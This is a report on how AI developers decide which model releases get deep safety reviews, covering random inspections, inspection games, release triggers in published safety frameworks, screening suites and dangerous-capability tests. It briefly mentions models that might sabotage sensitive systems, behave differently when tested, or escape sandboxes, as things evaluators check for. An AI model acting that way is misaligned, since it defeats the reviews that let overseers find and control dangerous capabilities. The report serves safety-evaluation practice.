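Britain's 2005 Hampton review recommended that regulators target inspections by risk. As Black and Baldwin recount, it also recommended always including a few random inspections to check whether the risk assessments were valid. Black and Baldwin add that random inspections reveal new risks only if inspectors look beyond the usual checklist. A randomly chosen AI release should therefore get a deep, fairly open-ended review. If the team only repeats its standard tests, it will probably miss the same things as before.

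Suppose that the team faces the same three releases repeatedly and does such a review in one round out of ten, spending four of its 12 weeks on C. The expected loss in that round rises from 21.0 to 33.3, an average increase of about 1.2 units per round over all ten. This increase is modest if the ranking might be badly wrong, but spending four weeks on C in every round would be hard to justify.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for a different purpose. Its auditors would check whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. They would have a fixed number of audits per period and wide discretion over what to audit. They could choose work because it was important or new, or because automated measures suggested that no human had reviewed it properly. The paper also recommends selecting some work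 at random to follow trends over time, which would require enough audits.

That condition is hard to meet in model review. Suppose that one in ten low-ranked releases has a serious flaw and that a deep review always finds it. A team would need 29 random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, which is more releases than OpenAI and Anthropic together launch in a year at their recent pace. If each review finds the flaw only 63% of the time, the number rises to 46. With three random reviews a year, a team might well find a problem that nobody expected, but it could not measure how common such problems are.

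Random reviews may also deter developers from cutting corners, because a developer that can predict which releases will escape a deep review can save effort on them. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from the arms control problems of the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

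*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with tickets on public transport. Passengers have no reason to pay if inspectors never check, but if inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the transport company spends a great deal on inspectors who collect no fines. The solution is to check at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that would be one journey in twenty, and a passenger would gain nothing on average by cheating. The real figures in Munich roughly matched the formula, yet the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not purely random.

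Arms control inspections aim to prevent violations. Avenhaus shows that if a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, it will comply when the chance of detection is above d/(b + d). Suppose a developer saves 1 unit by skipping part of its safety work and would lose 4 units if reviewers exposed it. The chance of detection then has to be above 20%. A four-week review that uncovers the shortcut 63% of the time would be enough if the developer expected each release to have a one-in-three chance of such a review, since the overall chance of detection would be 21%.

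Timing matters when the inspected party can count the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector spreads a small number of inspections over a longer series of periods. With one inspection for two periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should use it in the first period with a probability of one in three, because using it leaves the second period unguarded. If the inspector commits to such a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. By the same logic, an institute that announced in October that it had finished its deep reviews for the year would have no deterrent effect in November. Other work combines the timing problem with the division of effort. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes a model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which an inspector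 divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties.

Random reviews may not deter AI developers, though, because outside evaluators can't veto a release and the penalty may therefore be too small. If developers can refuse random reviews, those with something to hide are the most likely to refuse. Random selection should work better inside a company, where the safety team can choose among releases from different product teams, or under a law that gives inspectors a right of access. Even then, it can deter only deliberate shortcuts, so it won't prevent the many latent flaws that developers don't know about either.

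### The case against a precise formula

Regulators in food safety, finance and environmental protection already score firms on how much harm they could cause and how likely that harm is, and use the scores to decide which firms to inspect. Baldwin and Black (2016) summarise the core proposal of this approach, known as risk-based regulation, as focusing on the most serious risks to a regulator's objectives.

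Black and Baldwin see a place for this approach, but they object to treating it as a neutral calculation. Deciding how bad each kind of harm is and how much risk is acceptable is political, and those decisions are hard to see once they are inside a scoring system. In the three-release example, the split depends on Lᵢ. If one reviewer gives a biological attack a loss of 1,000 units and another gives it 10,000, the formula will produce exact-looking weeks for both, but more testing can't settle their disagreement because it is about values.

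The people who set the scores can also be wrong in the same direction. Some regulators reviewed their old assessments and found that their supervisors had routinely overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. Reviewers of AI models make a comparable judgement when they estimate how well safeguards will hold up.

Scores also capture new risks poorly. Black and Baldwin call officials' attachment to indicators they developed from past harms "model myopia". Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators assumed that turning loans into tradable securities spread the risk and made the system safer, but it allowed dangerous concentrations to build up. Regulators also examined firms one at a time and paid too little attention to the connections between them. An AI review team that scores each release separately could make a similar mistake by rating a weakness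 as minor in each of ten models when an attacker could use it against all ten.

When a developer is slow to provide access, each week spent reviewing its models achieves little. Giving the developer low priority for that reason would reward obstruction, but giving it high priority because of the delay would use reviewers' time where it does the least good. Black and Baldwin recommend scoring a firm's risk and its responsiveness separately, so that officials have to make this choice openly.

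The gain from exact optimisation can be small. In the three-release example, dividing effort in proportion to expected loss leaves 21.5 units, about half a unit more than the best split. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) reports a comparable result for evaluating AI systems by auditing computer-aided design programs. With a fixed budget, deeper audits could make the evaluation less reliable because they left room for fewer tasks. However, optimising depth and coverage together did not consistently beat good rules with a fixed depth. The calculation was more useful for identifying the largest source of uncertainty.

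No AI developer or regulator is known to divide expert review between releases with a formula like the one above. They publish little about how they assign staff, so some may do so privately. Even regulators with formal scoring systems don't always follow the scores when assigning inspectors. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, at one time spent about 60% of its inspection resources on investigating accidents. A regulator that openly gives some firms little attention can be blamed if one of them later causes serious harm. Black and Baldwin found that when senior managers don't accept this risk in advance, their staff protect themselves by working on whatever might later attract blame.

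## Rules that decide which releases get a full assessment

Developers use triggers rather than a formula. A trigger is a written condition, and any release that meets one must get a full assessment. Staff can apply a trigger without estimating how likely a flaw is or how much harm it would do, and managers can't easily use an urgent launch as a reason to skip the review. Both advantages depend on precise wording, but most current triggers leave a lot to the developer's judgement.

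### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic tests each new model for its system card, but it assesses the overall risk of its models on a separate schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report brings together what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. It covers every model that is publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

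Anthropic applies a stricter test to internal models. It includes one if the model could pose risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment and those risks significantly exceed the ones in an earlier report. In high-stakes misalignment, a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company qualifies automatically.

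Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The earlier analysis may be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document, and must concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on interpretation. Because cyber attacks are not among the listed risks, a model that had improved only at breaking into networks might need no separate analysis, depending on how Anthropic reads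 "more capable".

OpenAI starts from its danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, including a significant internal one, that substantially extends what AI can do
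- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning, open weights or major new features
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability

Every covered model goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, can then request expert-led work. The group also decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear.

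OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Unlike the separate Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for training compute. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training that added abilities. Every six months it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. A planned release may be delayed, however. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and if it had left an older report unchanged because of that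 launch, the report would have stayed out of date for longer than planned.

Newer rules apply when a model moves from one setting to another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation even earlier, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training through trial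 and feedback) may continue.

These rules are scattered because OpenAI is still rewriting its main framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its training practices. By the start of December, it appears not to have published a successor to the April 2025 version of its main framework.

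*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's rules, with more risk domains and a revised assessment process. Under this version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, needs a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For AI research abilities, Google DeepMind extended the requirement to large-scale internal use.

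### What each kind of trigger costs and misses

| Kind of trigger | Cost of checking it | Releases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low for the raw figure, higher if the developer also has to estimate gains from better algorithms | Models that improve through reasoning methods, tools or distillation |
| Measured capability gain | Automated tests on every candidate and a comparable result for an earlier model | Models with abilities that the tests don't cover or draw out |
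| Elapsed time since an assessment | Almost none | Models that improve quickly before the time is up |
| New modality or tools | Low, if product teams report their changes | Models that use their old tools much better, and tools that customers add |
| New deployment setting | Low: a record of who can use the model and what it can reach | Models that change while their setting stays the same |
| Fixed reporting interval | Almost none, but the report itself takes regular expert time | Models that the developer launches and withdraws between reports |

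Anthropic has tried several such rules. Its 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency would have been enough to require an assessment.

Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning allowed it to unlock new capabilities with less training, so it could release better models more often. A rule that requires assessment above a compute threshold would be easy to apply but could miss such models. Anthropic's current policy has no compute threshold for deciding when to assess a model.

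Anthropic's original policy allowed at most three months between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, which gave its teams time to draw out the model's abilities better. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. Evaluating more often catches changes sooner, but it can use up the expert time needed to make the results informative.

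A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI acted on that possibility without waiting for proof, and the Frontier Governance Framework records the same approach in other cases. Under this approach, experts will sometimes spend weeks on a model that turns out to be below the threshold. Requiring proof before a full assessment would be circular, because the proof usually comes from the full assessment.

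Triggers based on new tools and settings take little effort to apply because product teams already know what they are about to launch. But those teams have to recognise a change as significant and tell the reviewers. OpenAI's phrase "significant new features" leaves unclear whether web browsing or a much longer memory would count.

### When a release can inherit an earlier conclusion

Developers can save a great deal of effort by comparing a new model with one that reviewers have already assessed in depth. If the older model was too weak to be dangerous and the new one is weaker still, a second full assessment is unlikely to change the conclusion. A careful comparison has five steps:

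1. Choose a reference model that has had a full assessment, and identify what its conclusion rests on.
2. Run the same tests on both models with the same tools, and put at least as much effort into elicitation on the new one.
3. Compare the results for each dangerous ability separately, allowing for measurement error.
4. Check that the new model will have the same users, access and safeguards.
5. Carry over the conclusion if the new model passes every comparison. Otherwise, carry out a full assessment.

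OpenAI has a rule like this for models it fine-tunes, distils or quantises. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model takes less computing power to run. If the original model was below the High threshold, the variant ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable than the original.

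The rule saves less work now that the leading models are above the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High or Critical in all three of OpenAI's categories, so OpenAI has no finding of low ability to carry over to its variants. OpenAI can often reuse safeguards from an earlier deployment, but it then needs to know whether they work as well on the variant, which a lower score on an ability test doesn't show.

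One problem with comparing average scores is that a new model can score lower than the reference model on average but higher in one area. Suppose the reference model scores 70 in biology and 40 in cyber, and the new model scores 50 and 55. The new model's average is lower, at 52.5 instead of 55, but its cyber score is 15 points higher. The training versions of Opus 4.6 had uneven strengths of this kind.

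Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order by chance. Suppose the reference model's true success rate is 60% and the new model's is 65%. If each attempts a separate random sample of 100 tasks, the new model will score no higher than the reference about one time in four. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce this error, as would using more tasks. A developer that wants to show that a model is no more dangerous should ask how large a gain the test could have missed, as well as which model scored higher.

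OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which model is stronger, particularly if specialists spent three weeks on the reference model and an automated suite ran for a day on the new one. The reference result can also go out of date. If somebody has since found a better way to connect models to software, both models may now be more dangerous than the original assessment suggested. Reviewers who applied that assessment to the new model would then be relying on a conclusion that is no longer true of the old one.

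Further training can change a model's behaviour without changing its ability much. A comparison based only on biological knowledge could have missed the drop in refusals that SecureBio found when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers. Safeguards can change too. Reviewers of Claude Opus 5 could carry over some conclusions about ability from Mythos 5, but they still had to check what ordinary users could do with the model after Anthropic loosened one safeguard.

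OpenAI faced criticism over an informal version of this argument when it launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing what safety testing a company has done. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the improvement in performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller reason in May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. He said the model brought no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, which had a system card.

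Heidecke's argument is reasonable as far as ability goes. The Preparedness Framework OpenAI published the day after the launch covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and GPT-4.1 may well have fallen outside it. The lack of a system card doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. But the critics were right that outsiders needed some evidence at launch. A short, area-by-area comparison with an assessed model would have taken far less work than a full system card and let outsiders check the claim that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

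### How small gains add up

A series of releases can cross a threshold even though each one is only slightly better than the last. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the last fully assessed model scored 50, a gain of 10 points triggers a full assessment, and each new release gains 6 points.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
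|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 62 | 6 | 12: full assessment |
| 3 | 68 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 74 | 6 | 12: full assessment |
| 5 | 80 | 6 | 6 |

If the developer compares each model with the one before, it never carries out a full assessment. If it uses a cumulative baseline, comparing each model with the last fully assessed one, it carries out full assessments at releases 2 and 4. Release 5 still reaches the danger level without a full assessment, because it is only 6 points better than release 4.

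A safety margin closes that gap. Let T be the danger threshold and g the gain that triggers an assessment. If the last fully assessed model scored s, any later release that hasn't triggered a new assessment must score less than s + g. As long as s is no higher than T − g, that release must be below T. In this example, T − g is 70. Once release 4 scores 74, the developer should either apply the stronger safeguards at that point or fully assess every later release. Because scores contain errors, the margin should be somewhat larger than g.

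Anthropic once planned a margin of this kind. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer before a dangerous level of ability, which would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. But Anthropic found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. It used rough predictions instead, and its 2024 policy called only for informal estimates of how much further progress would raise the scores. The calculation above is simple because it assumes that one score measures the danger and that we know the threshold, and neither assumption holds for biological or cyber risks.

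The choice of baseline is easier to improve. Under Anthropic's current rule for analyses between reports, the baseline includes every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, even if only in a system card. Each card can therefore raise the baseline for the next model. If five launches each bring a modest gain and a card with a modest analysis, there might be no launch that counts as "significantly more capable", even though the fifth model is far ahead of the last one that received a separate, deeper analysis. Anthropic could avoid this by raising the baseline only after an analysis of that depth.

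Companies have also used fixed baselines. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, because it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold for AI research. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after the launch. OpenAI instead used a named model to decide which training runs and evaluations needed close monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the requirement covered all work involving tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", and that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of that work.

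When every later model is compared with the same fixed baseline, small gains can't go unnoticed as they add up. After a year or so, however, nearly every important release will exceed the baseline, and the rule will no longer help decide which ones deserve more attention. Developers then have to choose a newer reference model, preferably one that has had a full assessment. They also need a running list of changes to tools, access and safeguards since that assessment, because an ability score won't include them.

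### Periodic reports instead of a full analysis for every launch

Anthropic's Risk Reports save effort mainly by letting experts analyse several models together. Under its policy, Anthropic expects them to group similar models and justify the grouping. A single discussion of who might build a biological weapon, or how well the company protects its model weights, can then apply to every model in the group. Each report also has a coverage date, so a last-minute launch doesn't require rewriting a nearly finished report. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 of the policy because it wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months.

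How much time periodic reports save depends on how often they appear. Anthropic made at least five launches between June and November 2026. Suppose a full risk analysis of a single launch takes eight expert-weeks, and a report on all the current models takes 16. Five separate analyses would take 40 expert-weeks. One report for the six months, plus a separate analysis of one significantly more capable model, would take 24. If reports appeared every three months instead, two reports and the same separate analysis would take 40. The expert-week estimates are invented, and they leave out the capability tests and system cards that each launch needs anyway.

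The drawback is delay. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January with a coverage date of 1 January, and the next report on 31 July. A model released on 2 January might not be covered until the July report, almost seven months after its release. The January report may mention it, but the policy doesn't require complete information about anything after the coverage date. If Anthropic withdraws the model before the next coverage date, it may never appear in a Risk Report.

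System cards fill part of this gap, and a large jump in ability should trigger a separate analysis. The changes most likely to be missed are therefore small ones that add up, such as a slightly better model, a looser classifier and a new tool introduced in different months. Anthropic must either keep its safeguards in line with its last Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. It also promises to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. To keep that promise, someone has to consider the combined effect each time the company makes a change, but the policy sets no deadline or required test for this.

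When an internal model qualifies for a report, Anthropic will also discuss whether the deployments it has approved since its last report still seem reasonable given what it has since learned. This gives staff a reason to record their arguments when they approve a deployment. It can also show that a trigger was too weak, but by then the model may have been in use inside the company for months.

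## How the depth of a review is set

Once a trigger brings a release into review, developers usually begin with tests that take little expert time, and add more demanding ones if the danger is still in doubt. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it reviewed two models launched in the same autumn to different depths. It checked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, for chemical and biological danger with automated tests only, because the model was not at the frontier. It used both automated tests and manual testing by experts for Claude Opus 5.5, then its most capable general-release model.

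### From automated tests to human trials

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that its members use. A relative assessment compares a new model with one reviewers already know. A bottleneck assessment tests for the skills whose absence stops most would-be attackers today. A threat simulation has people or a model carry out a large part of an attack with harmless stand-ins. Adding stronger elicitation and expert red-teaming to these three gives about five levels of review depth.

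| Step | Cost | What it can show | Result that sends a model further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening suite | Days, mostly of computing time | Whether the model is clearly weaker than one already reviewed | Scores close to a danger level, or a large jump |
| Stronger elicitation | Little for a small upgrade, more for a big one | Whether a low score came from refusals or poor tools | Scores that now reach the danger level |
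| Bottleneck assessment | A few days to two weeks | Whether a skill that attackers lack is still out of reach | The model gets past every known bottleneck |
| Expert red-teaming | Days to weeks of specialists' time | Whether the model's help would work in practice | Experts find no weakness that would stop an attacker |
| Human uplift trial | Up to 400 hours of participants' time in one trial of Claude Opus 4.6 | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | None: the result informs the choice of safeguards |

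Developers don't always follow the steps in order. They may run several at once, or hold a human trial early to check their assumptions about the other steps.

The screening suite takes little time to run, but experts have to build it first. OpenAI used four automated biology tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached its High threshold. OpenAI and SecureBio recruited 36, 19 and 12 experts, respectively, to measure how well people do on three of them. A developer can reuse the tests on many models, but only until they are saturated, and OpenAI thinks two of the four may already be.

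Bottleneck assessments assume that one sufficiently hard step can stop an attack. If a novice can't do the laboratory work, a model that explains everything else should add little danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may choose the wrong step, and that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. Improvements in the other steps matter too. For example, if an attack has five independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, the overall chance of success is about 0.06%. A model that raises the first four to 90% and doesn't help with the fifth raises the overall chance to about 0.66%, roughly ten times as much, but a tester who examined only the fifth step would report no change.

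Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, makes a related objection to Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons. As he reads it, the threshold now depends on a single bottleneck, the shortage of the very best virologists. He argues that many smaller barriers also protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with less eminent scientists. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which barriers matter. A finding of "below the threshold" is therefore reliable only to the extent that the threat model behind it is sound.

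Expert red-teaming can reveal why a model fails. The experts who examined Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that a non-expert would not notice. Anthropic used these weaknesses as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Experts can also assess whether a high-scoring answer would work in practice. On a test of evading DNA-order screening, one of GPT-6 Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both parts. Specialists who then read the answer doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable, so its practical danger remained uncertain.

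A human uplift trial measures the danger most directly, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. It is also the easiest step to run with too few people. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 50% and each group has ten people, the group with the model will still do no better than the other about one time in nine. Laboratory trials also remove some of the difficulties an attacker would face, such as getting equipment and materials. The Forum considers these trials too expensive to repeat for every model and suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists one human trial in biology, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later, lists two, while OpenAI relied on earlier laboratory studies for GPT-6 Astra.

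### How OpenAI decides when to go deeper

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which has three main options. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory trials.

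Deep dives also check the automated tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company runs deep dives to make sure the scalable evaluations "are measuring the right things". This purpose is easy to neglect because a deep dive on a model that looks safe will usually find nothing.

Astra's results on the four biology tests show why the group can't simply read off the scores:

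| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, the conclusion depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial refusals. If Astra would have got all 16 wrong, it is well below the threshold. OpenAI assumes it would have got them all right, which gives an upper bound of 90%. Leaving the 16 questions out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 86%. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold, and neither takes much work. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would give better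 evidence than either.

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology without a new laboratory trial after the model exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests. It did a deeper review in cybersecurity, where the automated results were harder to interpret. In one ExploitBench task, for example, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore had its own experts supervise attacks on a browser and an operating system. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer it away from dead ends, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone. After its first success against the browser, Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the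 cybersecurity designation followed weeks of testing.

The framework largely leaves it to the Safety Advisory Group to decide when to do a deep dive. The group can therefore respond to problems, such as contamination, that a fixed score would miss, but a company in a hurry can also decide that it already has enough evidence. An unexpectedly low score is one sign that it may need more. On a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from the score whether Astra was worse at the biology or something had gone wrong with the test, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating further in such cases.

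### A worked example of screening

A screening suite saves expert time only if it flags most of the dangerous models. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, two of which are dangerous, and its experts have 27 weeks in total. If they divide the time equally, each checkpoint gets 1.35 weeks. Under the detection formula used earlier, 1 − exp(−0.25x) for x weeks of work, the experts will find about 0.57 dangerous checkpoints out of two on average.

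Now suppose that the developer screens all 20 checkpoints first. The screen flags 90% of dangerous checkpoints and 20% of safe ones, so on average it flags 1.8 dangerous checkpoints and 3.6 safe ones, or 5.4 in total. The experts can spend five weeks on each. Their chance of finding the danger in five weeks is 71%, so they find 1.8 × 0.71, or about 1.3 dangerous checkpoints. Screening more than doubles the number found, even though two-thirds of the flagged checkpoints are safe.

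A screen's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags. If we call it s, the expected number found is about 2s × [1 − exp(−6.75/(2s + 3.6))]. The result falls quickly as the screen gets worse:

| Sensitivity | Checkpoints flagged | Weeks for each | Dangerous checkpoints found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.77 |
| 36% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 0.57 |
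| 20% | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0.33 |
| No screen, equal time | 20 | 1.35 | 0.57 |

If the screen's sensitivity is below about 36%, the developer would do better without it. More weeks of expert time can't make up for the dangerous checkpoints the screen misses, because nobody reviews a checkpoint once the screen has cleared it. At 50% sensitivity, for example, the screen clears one of the two dangerous checkpoints on average.

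A real screen can be less sensitive if the model refuses questions it could answer, the testers give it poor tools, the suite leaves out the relevant skill, or the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Developers can't easily measure the sensitivity, because they would have to do in-depth reviews of many of the models that the screen cleared.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to flag too many models, since missing a dangerous one is worse than running an unnecessary test. But with a fixed number of experts, flagging more models leaves less time to review each one, so the experts can end up missing more of the dangerous ones. Suppose a looser screen flags 98% of dangerous checkpoints but also 40% of safe ones. The experts then have 9.2 checkpoints to review, with just under three weeks for each, and find only about 1.0 dangerous checkpoints.

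A second, quicker step solves this problem. Suppose engineers spend half a week on stronger elicitation for each of the 9.2 checkpoints, and this keeps 95% of the dangerous ones and a quarter of the safe ones. About 3.7 checkpoints then remain. Even if the engineers' time comes out of the same 27 weeks, the experts have just over six weeks for each checkpoint and find about 1.5 of the dangerous ones. This calculation assumes that the second step doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both steps use a version of the model that refuses biology questions, they may well miss the same danger.

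### Dividing the work between risk fields

Biology experts can't do much about a cyber question, so a developer also has to decide which fields to examine within each release and how deeply. OpenAI tests every covered release in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be included, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines a severe danger as one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

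These criteria keep the list short, but because a risk must be measurable to be on it, a danger that nobody knows how to test gets less regular attention, even if it could be just as bad. OpenAI puts several such dangers, including autonomous replication, in a separate research category that it reviews periodically. It handles persuasion outside the framework. The framework addresses misalignment indirectly, by requiring a report on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model reaches High or Critical in any of the three fields.

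Counting the tests in two reviews from September 2026 gives a rough idea of where the work went. Irregular, listed in the table, is a security company that tests AI models' cyber abilities.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 10 automated tests, plus 7 tests and a manual review by SecureBio | Automated tests and expert red-teaming |
| Cybersecurity | 6 automated tests, 2 expert-supervised attacks and 3 sets of tests by Irregular | No test named |
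| AI research ability | 5 automated tests | An engineering test, a combined capability index, a judgement of how fast research is moving, and tests by METR |
| Misalignment | At least 9 tests, one of them a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks | A sandbox-escape test, tests of hidden tasks and a broader audit |

Anthropic's entries come from a summary of selected results, so its shorter lists don't mean it did less testing. It probably tested Opus 5.5's cyber abilities too, since its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 discusses four cyber evaluations in depth, even though Sonnet 5 is far weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

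The counts are also a poor measure of expert time. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, while one of its cyber tests has 869 attack challenges. Biology has the most entries, but all ten of OpenAI's own biology tests are automated, and two of them were being phased out. OpenAI has no separate chemistry tests in this list. It uses the biology results for both fields because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe than chemical ones.

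The two expert-supervised attacks were in cybersecurity, where the decision was closest, and their results differed from those of shorter tests. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The targets may have differed, and OpenAI let Astra work for many hours. Whatever the reason for the different results, a review that ended with Irregular's tests would have missed evidence that mattered to the Critical designation.

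AI research ability looked less urgent. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which was still below the indicative threshold for High. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and classified it as High in that field. A field where a model is below the threshold at one launch may therefore need experts at the next, and they have to start building harder tests before those tests are needed.

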